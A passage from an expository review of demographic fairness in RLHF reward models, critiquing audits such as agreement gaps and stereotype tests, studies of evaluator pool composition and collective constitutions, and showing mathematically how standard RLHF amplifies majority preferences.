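Elle's best-matched income group is the same one, which is a worrying coincidence, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models. Elle varied the wording and the order of the choices for one question and found the reward rankings stable. This is evidence against a simple preference for the letter A, but not against compressed scores. A direct check would rank the 60 groups by how evenly their answers are spread and compare that ranking with how closely the reward models match each group. If the two rankings are nearly the same,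 the audit has mostly measured how evenly each group's answers are spread. Until someone does this check, Elle's results are weak evidence that reward models share the views of poorer Southerners.

### Stereotype tests

Elle also ran the seven models on two older tests of stereotyping, whose designers labelled the answers. Each BBQ item consists of a situation and a question about it. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", unless the item includes an extra sentence in which the Christian confesses. Each StereoSet item has a context, such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East", and three continuations: one stereotyped, one that reverses the stereotype and one unrelated to the context.

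The seven models showed no common pattern. On BBQ, Ultra, Starling and LLM-Blender were fairly accurate, the two Pythia-based OpenAssistant models leaned towards "unknown", and Beaver never chose "unknown". With that option removed, Beaver was right about 50% of the time when the stereotyped answer was correct and 40% when the other answer was. The ten-point difference suggests a lean towards stereotypes, but random guessing would have scored better overall, so Beaver probably couldn't interpret the questions. On StereoSet, Ultra and LLM-Blender mostly picked the stereotype. Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models scored the irrelevant sentence highest about as often as either of the others, which again suggests poor language ability more than bias.

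Newer reward models handle the language better, and their results are easier to interpret. The preference for gender stereotypes that Ghazaryan and Dönmez found in leading models is widespread. On StereoSet, 12 of 16 stand-alone reward models showed it significantly, and none showed the reverse. The researchers counted only which of two continuations scored higher, so the scale of the rewards didn't affect the results. They used irrelevant sentences as a control, and four of the five models studied in depth ranked a relevant but stereotyped continuation above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, had looked the best at avoiding stereotypes, but it ranked the irrelevant sentence higher 56% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it behaved like the other four, and its overall preference for avoiding stereotypes disappeared.

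### The agreement gap

A stereotype test uses its designers' labels, so it says nothing about how closely a reward model follows the judgements of women, Muslims or pensioners. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured this with the agreement gap. They used PRISM, whose participants filled in a demographic survey, talked to several chatbots and scored the answers. For every two answers to the same prompt, Li and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked them as the participant had. Most characteristics divide people into more than two groups, so the team compared the extremes:

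gap = agreement of the best-matched group − agreement of the worst-matched group

Only the order of the scores counts, so neither the level nor the scale of the rewards affects the result.

The team tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on nine characteristics. The last column below counts the models for which a chi-squared test found a significant difference between groups (p below 0.05):

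| Characteristic | Groups compared | People in the smallest group | Gap, lowest to highest of nine models (points) | Models with a significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
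| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that religion, ethnicity and location matter most, and suggest that this is because companies recruit evaluators unevenly around the world. They think the gaps are smaller for gender and education because evaluators are more evenly spread across those groups.

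Of the 81 tests, 58 gave p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would give about four, so some of the differences are very likely real. But the p-values are too low if the test treated every comparison as independent, as a standard chi-squared test does, because PRISM participants contributed about 20 interactions each on average and one person's judgements tend to be similar.

The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether it is statistically significant. The reward model RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not significant (p = 0.22) and a gender gap of 1.0 point that barely was (p = 0.047). Another model, FsfairX, had a religion gap of 10.0 points that was significant, with a p-value of about 0.00000005. Education gaps were generally as large as age gaps, but they were significant for two models, while age gaps were significant for eight.

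### Why many small groups produce a large gap

The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so sampling error alone can produce one. Suppose a reward model agreed with all ten religious groups exactly 65% of the time. The measured rates would still differ, because each comes from a limited sample. The typical error for a group with n independent comparisons is √(0.65 × 0.35 / n). This is 0.4 percentage points for PRISM's non-religious participants, who had 14,049 interactions, and 6.6 points for its three Sikhs, who had 52. PRISM also had only five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The groups with the largest errors tend to determine the gap, and each extra group adds another chance of an extreme value.

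The group sizes that Li and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of this effect. If every interaction supplied one independent comparison, a reward model that treated all groups equally would still show an average religion gap of about 11 points. For gender, where men and women had over 13,000 interactions each and non-binary participants had 448, the average gap would be about 2 points. The real noise could be lower, because some interactions supplied several comparisons, or higher, because comparisons by the same person are not independent. But these estimates are close to the gaps that Li and colleagues measured, so the large religion gaps are not good evidence that reward models treat religious groups less equally than they treat men and women.

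*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common fairness measures that summarize group differences come out too high on average, and warns that developers who trust them may give up more accuracy than necessary. The excess in one of these measures, the variance between groups, comes from the sampling variance within each group, so an auditor can estimate it and subtract it. The gap between the highest and lowest group has no such simple correction, but an auditor can shuffle the group labels among participants many times, recalculate the gap each time, and see how often chance produces one as large as the real one.

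Larger samples would not fix another weakness of the comparison, which is that PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each group judged different answers to different questions. If older participants asked more about contested politics, where two answers might be about equally good, a reward model would agree with them less often even if it reflected their preferences perfectly. An audit could separate the effect of the group from the effect of the questions only if members of different groups judged the same pairs of answers.

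Li and colleagues also say that larger models tend to be fairer, though they note that the models' training data differed too. But the largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had the biggest religion gap, 16.1 points. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B make a more useful comparison because they started from the same language model and trained on different mixtures of preference data. Group differences were significant for all nine characteristics in RM-Mistral-7B and for six in Eurus-RM-7B. This suggests that the preference data affect these differences, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

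### Group opinions written by a language model

In a second test, Li and colleagues checked whether reward models score some groups' opinions higher than others'. They took controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, from a set of 710. They prompted language models such as GPT-4o to imagine being a member of a given group and answer in 50 words or fewer. Reward models then scored the answers. Of the ten religious categories, "non-religious" answers had the highest average score (−6.33), and "Buddhist" and "folk religion" answers had the lowest (about −7.23 each). "Non-binary" answers averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for "male" and −5.47 for "female".

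A language model wrote these answers, so they show how it portrays Buddhists or non-binary people. A model told to answer as a Buddhist may well mention Buddhism in reply to a question about gambling. A reward model could give that answer a lower score for irrelevance without penalising the opinions Buddhists hold. The test may therefore be closer to the prefix audit by Kumar and colleagues than to a survey of opinion. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues built their repair method, FaRM, to equalise the scores of such synthetic answers.

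They also checked the regional results against CIVICS, a dataset of statements on civic values from real institutions in several countries. Average scores again differed by country, which they take as support, but the regions ranked differently. Answers written as if from the US or Northern America scored highest in the synthetic test, while in CIVICS the Canadian statements came second from last, at 0.70, just above the Australian ones. Italian statements scored highest, at 2.24. The CIVICS statements also differ in topic and in how much they read like official prose, so they don't isolate the effect of geography.

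### Research fields as groups

One audit uses text that experts wrote instead of survey answers or imitations. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, argue that tests with identical prompts miss an important source of unfairness, because people from different groups ask different questions. A chatbot could treat everyone alike on the same question and still serve some groups worse on the questions they ask.

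Song and colleagues treat eight research fields on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, as occupational groups: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, systems science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each field, they collected 2,000 papers, turned every title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the answer. They assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

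Differences in scores between fields were highly significant for all eight models, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly in each model. But the test compares scores across different prompts, and a constant difference between fields would not affect training.

Song and colleagues try to correct for reward models' different scales by dividing the largest difference between fields by the model's average score. This makes matters worse, because the zero point is arbitrary too. If two fields average 0.5 and 1.5, the difference is 100% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score lowers this to 9% without changing the model's preferences. The published values run from 10% to 263%, except for one of −112%, which is negative because that model's average score was negative.

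The evidence doesn't support their conclusion from this measure that the reward models with the highest benchmark ranks are also the fairest. Nemotron-4-340B, one of the two models that looked fairest, had the second-strongest evidence of differences between fields in the standard statistical test, which does not depend on the zero point. The other, ArmoRM, favoured quite different fields from Nemotron-4-340B (the correlation between the two models' averages was −0.26).

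Their point about different questions still holds despite these problems, and the same papers could be used to test it better. An auditor could pair each real abstract with a worse one for the same title, then check whether the reward model gives the real one the higher score equally often in every field. That would still be an audit of subject matter, so to learn anything about women, Muslims or people on low incomes, the auditor would need prompts and judgements from them.

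### Calculating and reporting an agreement gap

Suppose an auditor has judgements from three groups, in which each person compared 20 pairs of answers. The reward model's ranking matches the person's in 7,800 of group A's 12,000 comparisons, 2,440 of group B's 4,000 and 54 of group C's 100.

| Group | People | Agreement | 95% interval if all comparisons are independent | 95% interval allowing for repeated judgements by one person |
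| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 65.0% | 64.1 to 65.9 | 63.8 to 66.2 |
| B | 200 | 61.0% | 59.5 to 62.5 | 58.9 to 63.1 |
| C | 5 | 54.0% | 44.2 to 63.8 | 40.4 to 67.6 |

The agreement gap is 65.0 − 54.0 = 11.0 points. If every comparison were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 1.2 to 20.8 points, and the auditor might report a significant bias against group C. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.05 between two judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements per person, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 and widens the intervals by 40%. The interval for the gap then includes zero, running from −2.7 to 24.7. The difference between A and B is only 4.0 points, but its interval, 1.6 to 6.4, excludes zero. This smaller difference is better supported, but the gap as Li and colleagues define it would leave it out.

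Auditors should therefore publish the number of people in each group as well as the number of comparisons, and calculate intervals by resampling people. Ghazaryan and Dönmez similarly resampled StereoSet's sentence pairs 10,000 times. The 78 pairs about religion were too few, because the result was distinguishable from zero for only one of the five models. No method gives a trustworthy interval for a group of five people, so the sensible options are to recruit more people or to exclude the group from the gap calculation and report the exclusion.

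The audit should report each group's level of agreement as well as the gap between groups. A reward model that agrees with group A 65% of the time and group B 61% of the time has the same gap as one that agrees with them 54% and 50% of the time, but the second is of little use to either group.

Finally, the audit should compare the reward model's agreement with each group to the ceiling set by disagreement within that group. If members of group A typically split 70 to 30 on a pair of answers and members of group B split 64 to 36, the ceilings are 70% and 64%. The reward model falls 5 points short of the ceiling for A and 3 points short for B, so it follows B more closely even though it agrees with B less often. An auditor can estimate these ceilings only if several members of each group have judged the same pairs. PRISM's data cannot be used for this because its participants each judged the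 answers in their own conversations.

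## The case for changing who judges

An audit can show that a reward model follows some groups' judgements more closely than others', but it doesn't change the data used to train the model. One remedy is to recruit different evaluators. This helps only if social groups judge the same answers differently and those differences affect what the language model writes after training. Supporters of broader evaluator pools also argue on moral grounds that people affected by a system should have a say in shaping it, even if their involvement changes the outputs very little.

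### Different judgements of the same answers

PRISM's participants each judged answers to their own prompts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead had people rate answers from a shared set of 1,761. Each of the 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave 27,375 ratings in total. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time, although this count includes cases where one person agreed and another strongly agreed.

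Men gave lower ratings than women for toxicity and stereotypical bias. Black participants found the answers more sensitive and more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives found them more so than liberals did. Participants aged 51 to 60 found them less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. The 18% gap that Ali and colleagues report between men's and women's toxicity ratings is a difference in odds. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Likewise, the 44% gap they report on emotional awareness means that if 40% of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 49% of otherwise similar Black participants would.

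These differences are moderate. The analysis tested 14 characteristics against five qualities, and only seven of the 70 results were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Five of the seven had p-values of 0.002 or lower, so most of the seven are probably real. Living in Germany rather than the US made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, so a developer who added Germans to an American pool would have gained little on these items.

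### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali and colleagues then trained language models on each group's ratings separately. They used DPO, treating the higher-rated of two answers as the preferred one. Each side of a comparison got the same number of ratings. They repeated the training on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the new answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

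Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. All three differences, about 3 to 5 points out of 100, were statistically significant. Each was confined to the quality rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

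This is good evidence that the make-up of an evaluator pool can affect a model's outputs. But the seven models provide less replication than their number suggests, because all seven learned from the same people. The comparison between Black and White evaluators depends on 138 Black participants, who supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If those participants were unusual, every model would have learned the same quirks. A useful control would be to train models on two random halves of one group and measure how much the models differ.

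The material was also likely to divide people. Ali and colleagues chose prompts about gender so that everyone would judge the same topic, but men and women seem especially likely to differ on it. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering. The researchers ran it both without instructions and with instructions to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings of an answer in the voice of a Republican voter are a poor guide to how they would rate help with a tax form. The seven models the team trained were also uncensored versions, so training could reduce their toxicity more than it could a commercial chatbot's.

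The choice of judge is a bigger problem for the argument, because GPT-4o-mini scored every group's model by a single standard of what counted as better. Taken at face value, its scores support narrowing the pool of raters to women for reducing toxicity, and to liberals or White people for raising emotional awareness. The case for diversity depends instead on comparisons such as whether Black users find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware than one trained on White participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues did not ask participants to judge the trained models' answers, so this remains unknown.

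Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps people who credit most answers with emotional awareness give a model less to learn from. Or perhaps the models did learn what Black participants value, but GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, failed to detect it. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 answers, with 85% agreement on average. That sample is too small to rule out a bias of 3 to 5 points, and the check could not reveal a bias that the experts shared.

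### Rating scales, disagreement and the training method

The other three experiments kept the evaluators the same and changed how training used their ratings. Training on the full five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Merging the scale into three points lowered it by 0.225, and a two-point scale lowered it by 0.198. Ali and colleagues conclude that binary feedback wastes information. It probably does, but they made the binary version by discarding every neutral rating, so it also had less data.

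The next experiment compared ways of handling disagreement between the people who rated the same answer:

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority vote for each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

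Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and take this as a sign that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as much data as majority voting, and about twenty times as much as requiring unanimity. The poor result for unanimous ratings may simply reflect how few there were.

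Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, because both use one label per answer. Averaging did much better, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. But majority voting was at a disadvantage here, because about three evaluators choosing among five ratings often produce no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting barely improved on using one person's rating. The experiment supports keeping more detail from each judgement, but it doesn't show that minority groups' views were preserved in the trained models, because the only outcome measured was GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score.

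The last experiment trained models to reduce toxicity and raise emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Training with DPO on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness itself. Much of what these uncensored models learned may therefore have been a generally milder manner.

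Technical choices affected toxicity more than the evaluators' gender did. Replacing men's ratings with women's changed the toxicity score by 0.035, compared with 0.044 for using a five-point scale instead of a binary one, 0.084 for using every rating instead of the majority vote, and 0.139 for using DPO instead of GRPO. A developer who only wanted less toxic output would do better to start with the training method. The evaluators' background mattered more for emotional awareness, where the differences between groups were over half as large as the whole gain from training.

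### Democratic and Republican feedback

Some feedback comes from a product's own users, so the evaluator pool can change without the developer deciding to change it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if Democrats and Republicans favoured different chatbots and each chatbot learned from its own users.

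One experiment used simulated users based on OpinionQA. For each of 500 survey questions, a language model wrote eight candidate answers, each choosing one of the listed options, and fifty simulated users judged them. Simulated Democrats always preferred answers that chose the option most popular with real Democrats and rejected those that chose the least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same based on real Republicans' choices. One copy of the model was trained with DPO on the judgments of an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second copy on those of the reverse mix. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

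Averaged over five training runs per model, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the new questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

Törnberg and colleagues designed this as a stress test, and the feedback was more partisan than a 90/10 split suggests. If 55% of Republicans chose one option and 45% chose another, every simulated Republican would favour answers that matched the first. Real Republicans would disagree, so their combined feedback would favour that option much less strongly.

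With gentler training, using one pass through the data instead of two and a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only five of 160 questions for Qwen (3.1%) and six for Mistral (3.8%). Some of this could be random variation in training, which the main experiment can't rule out because it had no pair of copies trained on the same mix of users. Whether feedback from a partisan audience noticeably changes a model therefore depends heavily on how intensively the developer trains on it. Neither setting was meant to reproduce commercial practice.

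Small effects could still build up. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, increasing the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 raised the divergence from 20.6% to 32.9%, with the same questions and mix of users.

The effects also extended to topics missing from the training data. Törnberg and colleagues removed one policy area at a time, such as economic policy, and tested the copies on that area alone. Qwen's copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt format, and the differences followed party lines. The other models were less consistent. Mistral showed a stable partisan shift mainly on economic questions, and GPT-OSS's answers differed without always following party lines. Keeping immigration out of the preference data therefore might not stop a partisan pool from changing a model's answers about immigration.

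The experiment most relevant to diverse pools also used the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The team gradually replaced each copy's own audience with users drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The pattern is clear, though it comes from a single run at each level. Even with full pooling, the two copies learned from separate random draws of users, so their 3.8% divergence roughly indicates how much divergence arises by chance. Gentle training produced about the same divergence, which suggests that it had almost no partisan effect on which answers the models chose.

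Pooling made the two copies alike, but the experiment did not test whether both Democrats and Republicans would be satisfied with the result. Törnberg and colleagues say that pooling only moves the political question to "whose preferences define the shared target".

A mixed pool can also teach one model to give different answers to different people. In another experiment, the team trained models on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party stated in each prompt. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions. Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%, and GPT-OSS's results were inconsistent. Mistral had diverged least in the main experiment and Qwen most, so a model that diverges little in one setting may diverge more in the other. This pattern is only suggestive, because each model had one training run. Giving different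 answers to different users is still a practical concern for any developer who adds user profiles to diverse feedback.

Finally, the researchers simulated a market of 5,000 users and four chatbots. Users tended to choose the chatbot closest to their own politics. The researchers based this behaviour on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Each chatbot then moved towards the average view of its users. Small initial differences between the chatbots grew, and each attracted a more partisan audience. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between chatbots, the effect largely disappeared.

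The simulation shows how such a spiral could happen, but it doesn't predict one. It mainly assumed that politics affects users' choices strongly, near the top of the range that the earlier experiment supports. With less politically sensitive users, or a stronger pull back to neutral, the differences stopped growing. The team also has no evidence yet that users would notice the differences its training produced and choose based on them.

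### How the sample changes which model wins

Evaluators also influence which of several finished models a company releases. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants rated each of up to four models' answers to their opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

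Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, LLaMA-7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

How well a model did also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Groups also raised different topics. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did.

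To measure the consequences for users, Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment on their census-matched samples from the US and the UK. They drew a small group of people and picked the model that this group rated highest. They then checked how well that model suited everyone else, using its average rating and how often people chose it over the others they saw. They repeated the draw many times, with groups of 10 to 100 people from the whole sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

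Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups drawn from a single demographic tended to make worse choices for people outside it. In the US sample, for instance, groups of men chose worse models for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the US sample slightly better on average than those picked by representative groups of 100 Americans, but non-White participants were worse off. White people are the majority, so their preferences dominate the average. A company that measured only average satisfaction could conclude that the narrower pool was better. The argument for including minorities is therefore strongest when a developer cares about each group's satisfaction as well as the average.

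When the most popular model in the US sample appeared alongside three randomly selected others, people chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A representative pool of evaluators can find a better compromise, but no single model was most people's favourite in this sample.

PRISM's participants were far from representative of the world's population: all were English-speaking online workers, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. The experiment also concerns a choice between finished models, so it does not measure how much a different pool of evaluators would change a model during training.

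### The moral claim and public input

Kirk and colleagues argue that taking part can be valuable in itself, as a matter of justice. People know things about their own communities that developers don't, and most have no say over the use of their writing in pretraining. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, add the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. On this view, developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to identify the one true morality.

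These arguments hold even if a broader pool doesn't produce better scores, but only if participants have real influence. PRISM's participants rated answers for £9 an hour, which is a weak form of influence. Kirk and colleagues call such participation "thin" because the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits. They also warn that preferences are not always a good guide to anyone's interests. For instance, some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

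Some developers have gone further and asked the public what the rules should be. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, did this with Constitutional AI, which uses AI feedback based on a written list of principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the team had 275 statements.

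The software divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. The team then scored each statement by multiplying its share of support in one group by its share in the other, and kept those above about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would score 0.57 and fail, even though about 83% of all participants supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, calls the exercise promising but describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring rule gives some protection to the smaller voting group, but none to a religious or ethnic minority spread across both groups. The survey company's tools also did not let the team recruit by race.

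Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half of their ideas, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, the stereotype test that Elle also used. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

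Human raters also found the models about equally helpful. On safety, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The lower bias is encouraging, but it can't be credited to public involvement alone. Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles, and the model would presumably have learned the same thing. Both models were trained on the same helpfulness preference data, so the experiment changed who wrote the rules but not the evaluators. The team also didn't measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a trained model follows any specific principle.

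On OpinionQA, the model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' opinions less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model may have been doing what participants asked, since they had voted for impartiality. People can want a chatbot that doesn't share their views, but such a chatbot would score worse on an audit that compares its opinions with theirs.

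OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

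The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the document itself reflects public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from human preferences, which may have influenced how it read the rules. The figure is also an average, so a group with much lower agreement could go unnoticed.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its staff made those decisions without showing participants the final proposals, so the public had some influence over the rules but no power to decide them. The exercise measured agreement with a document, and OpenAI reported no effect on its models' answers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies of a similar size, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public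 feedback methods the company is investing in.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons for people's choices, using criteria that participants in the same survey had written and rated. One criterion was that an answer about universal basic income should present both sides. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers made a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

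They then tested both versions on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individual participants preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core version.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. Its score of 76% doesn't rule this out, because the crowd's ranking is also an average. Deleting every criterion that mattered mainly to a minority could change the score little or not at all.

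## The case for changing how judgements are combined

Adding minority evaluators to a pool may barely change the trained model if a single reward model still combines everyone's choices. Some researchers therefore want developers to change the aggregation rule as well as the mix of evaluators. They argue that standard RLHF gives even a modest majority of evaluators near-total control of the model's answers.

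### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 60% of evaluators always prefer answer A to a prompt and 40% always prefer answer B. The fitted score difference is the logarithm of the evaluators' odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The theoretical best solution for RLHF gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β), where π₀(y) is the starting probability and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds of A over B are therefore

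π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the odds are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. In effect, a β of 0.1 raises the evaluators' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. The same calculation for other pools gives:

| Evaluators who prefer A | Share of answers that are A, β = 1 | Share of answers that are A, β = 0.1 |
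| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

If a developer broadens the pool until B's supporters make up 40% of it instead of 10%, B's share of the answers rises from almost nothing to 2%. If B's supporters reach 60%, B's share jumps to 98%, and A's supporters become the neglected minority. With β this low, changing who is recruited affects the answers a great deal when the pool is near an even split and hardly at all otherwise.

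*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this problem preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. The paper shows that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the starting model. A β of 1 reproduces the evaluators' split only if the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. If it writes A nine times as often as B, training on the 60/40 pool produces a model that writes A 93% of the time. If it writes B nine times as often, A's share falls to 14%, although most evaluators prefer A. In tests with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the starting probabilities of two answers to the same prompt were usually very unequal. Xiao and colleagues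 suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length, since longer answers have lower probabilities.

### Reproducing the split

The proposed fix replaces the penalty for diverging from the starting model with a reward for variety. Training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). A model trained on the 60/40 pool therefore produces A 60% of the time, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

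With the simple version, OPT-1.3B began to write nonsense because the new objective no longer kept the model close to ordinary language. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the variety term only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the old penalty for the rest. With this change, the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 is a perfect match. The experiment measured agreement with a reward model, so it can't show whether any group of people was better served.

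Reproducing the split can also give fewer users the answer they prefer. If users are divided in the same way as evaluators, a model that always writes A gives 60% of them their preferred answer. A model that writes A 60% of the time does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). B's supporters get their answer 40% of the time instead of never, but A's supporters lose more in total than B's supporters gain.

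Some disagreement among evaluators is error. If 10% of evaluators overlook a false statement and prefer the answer containing it, a model that reproduced the split would make that statement 10% of the time. Standard RLHF suppresses both such mistakes and minority values because the reward model cannot distinguish between them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

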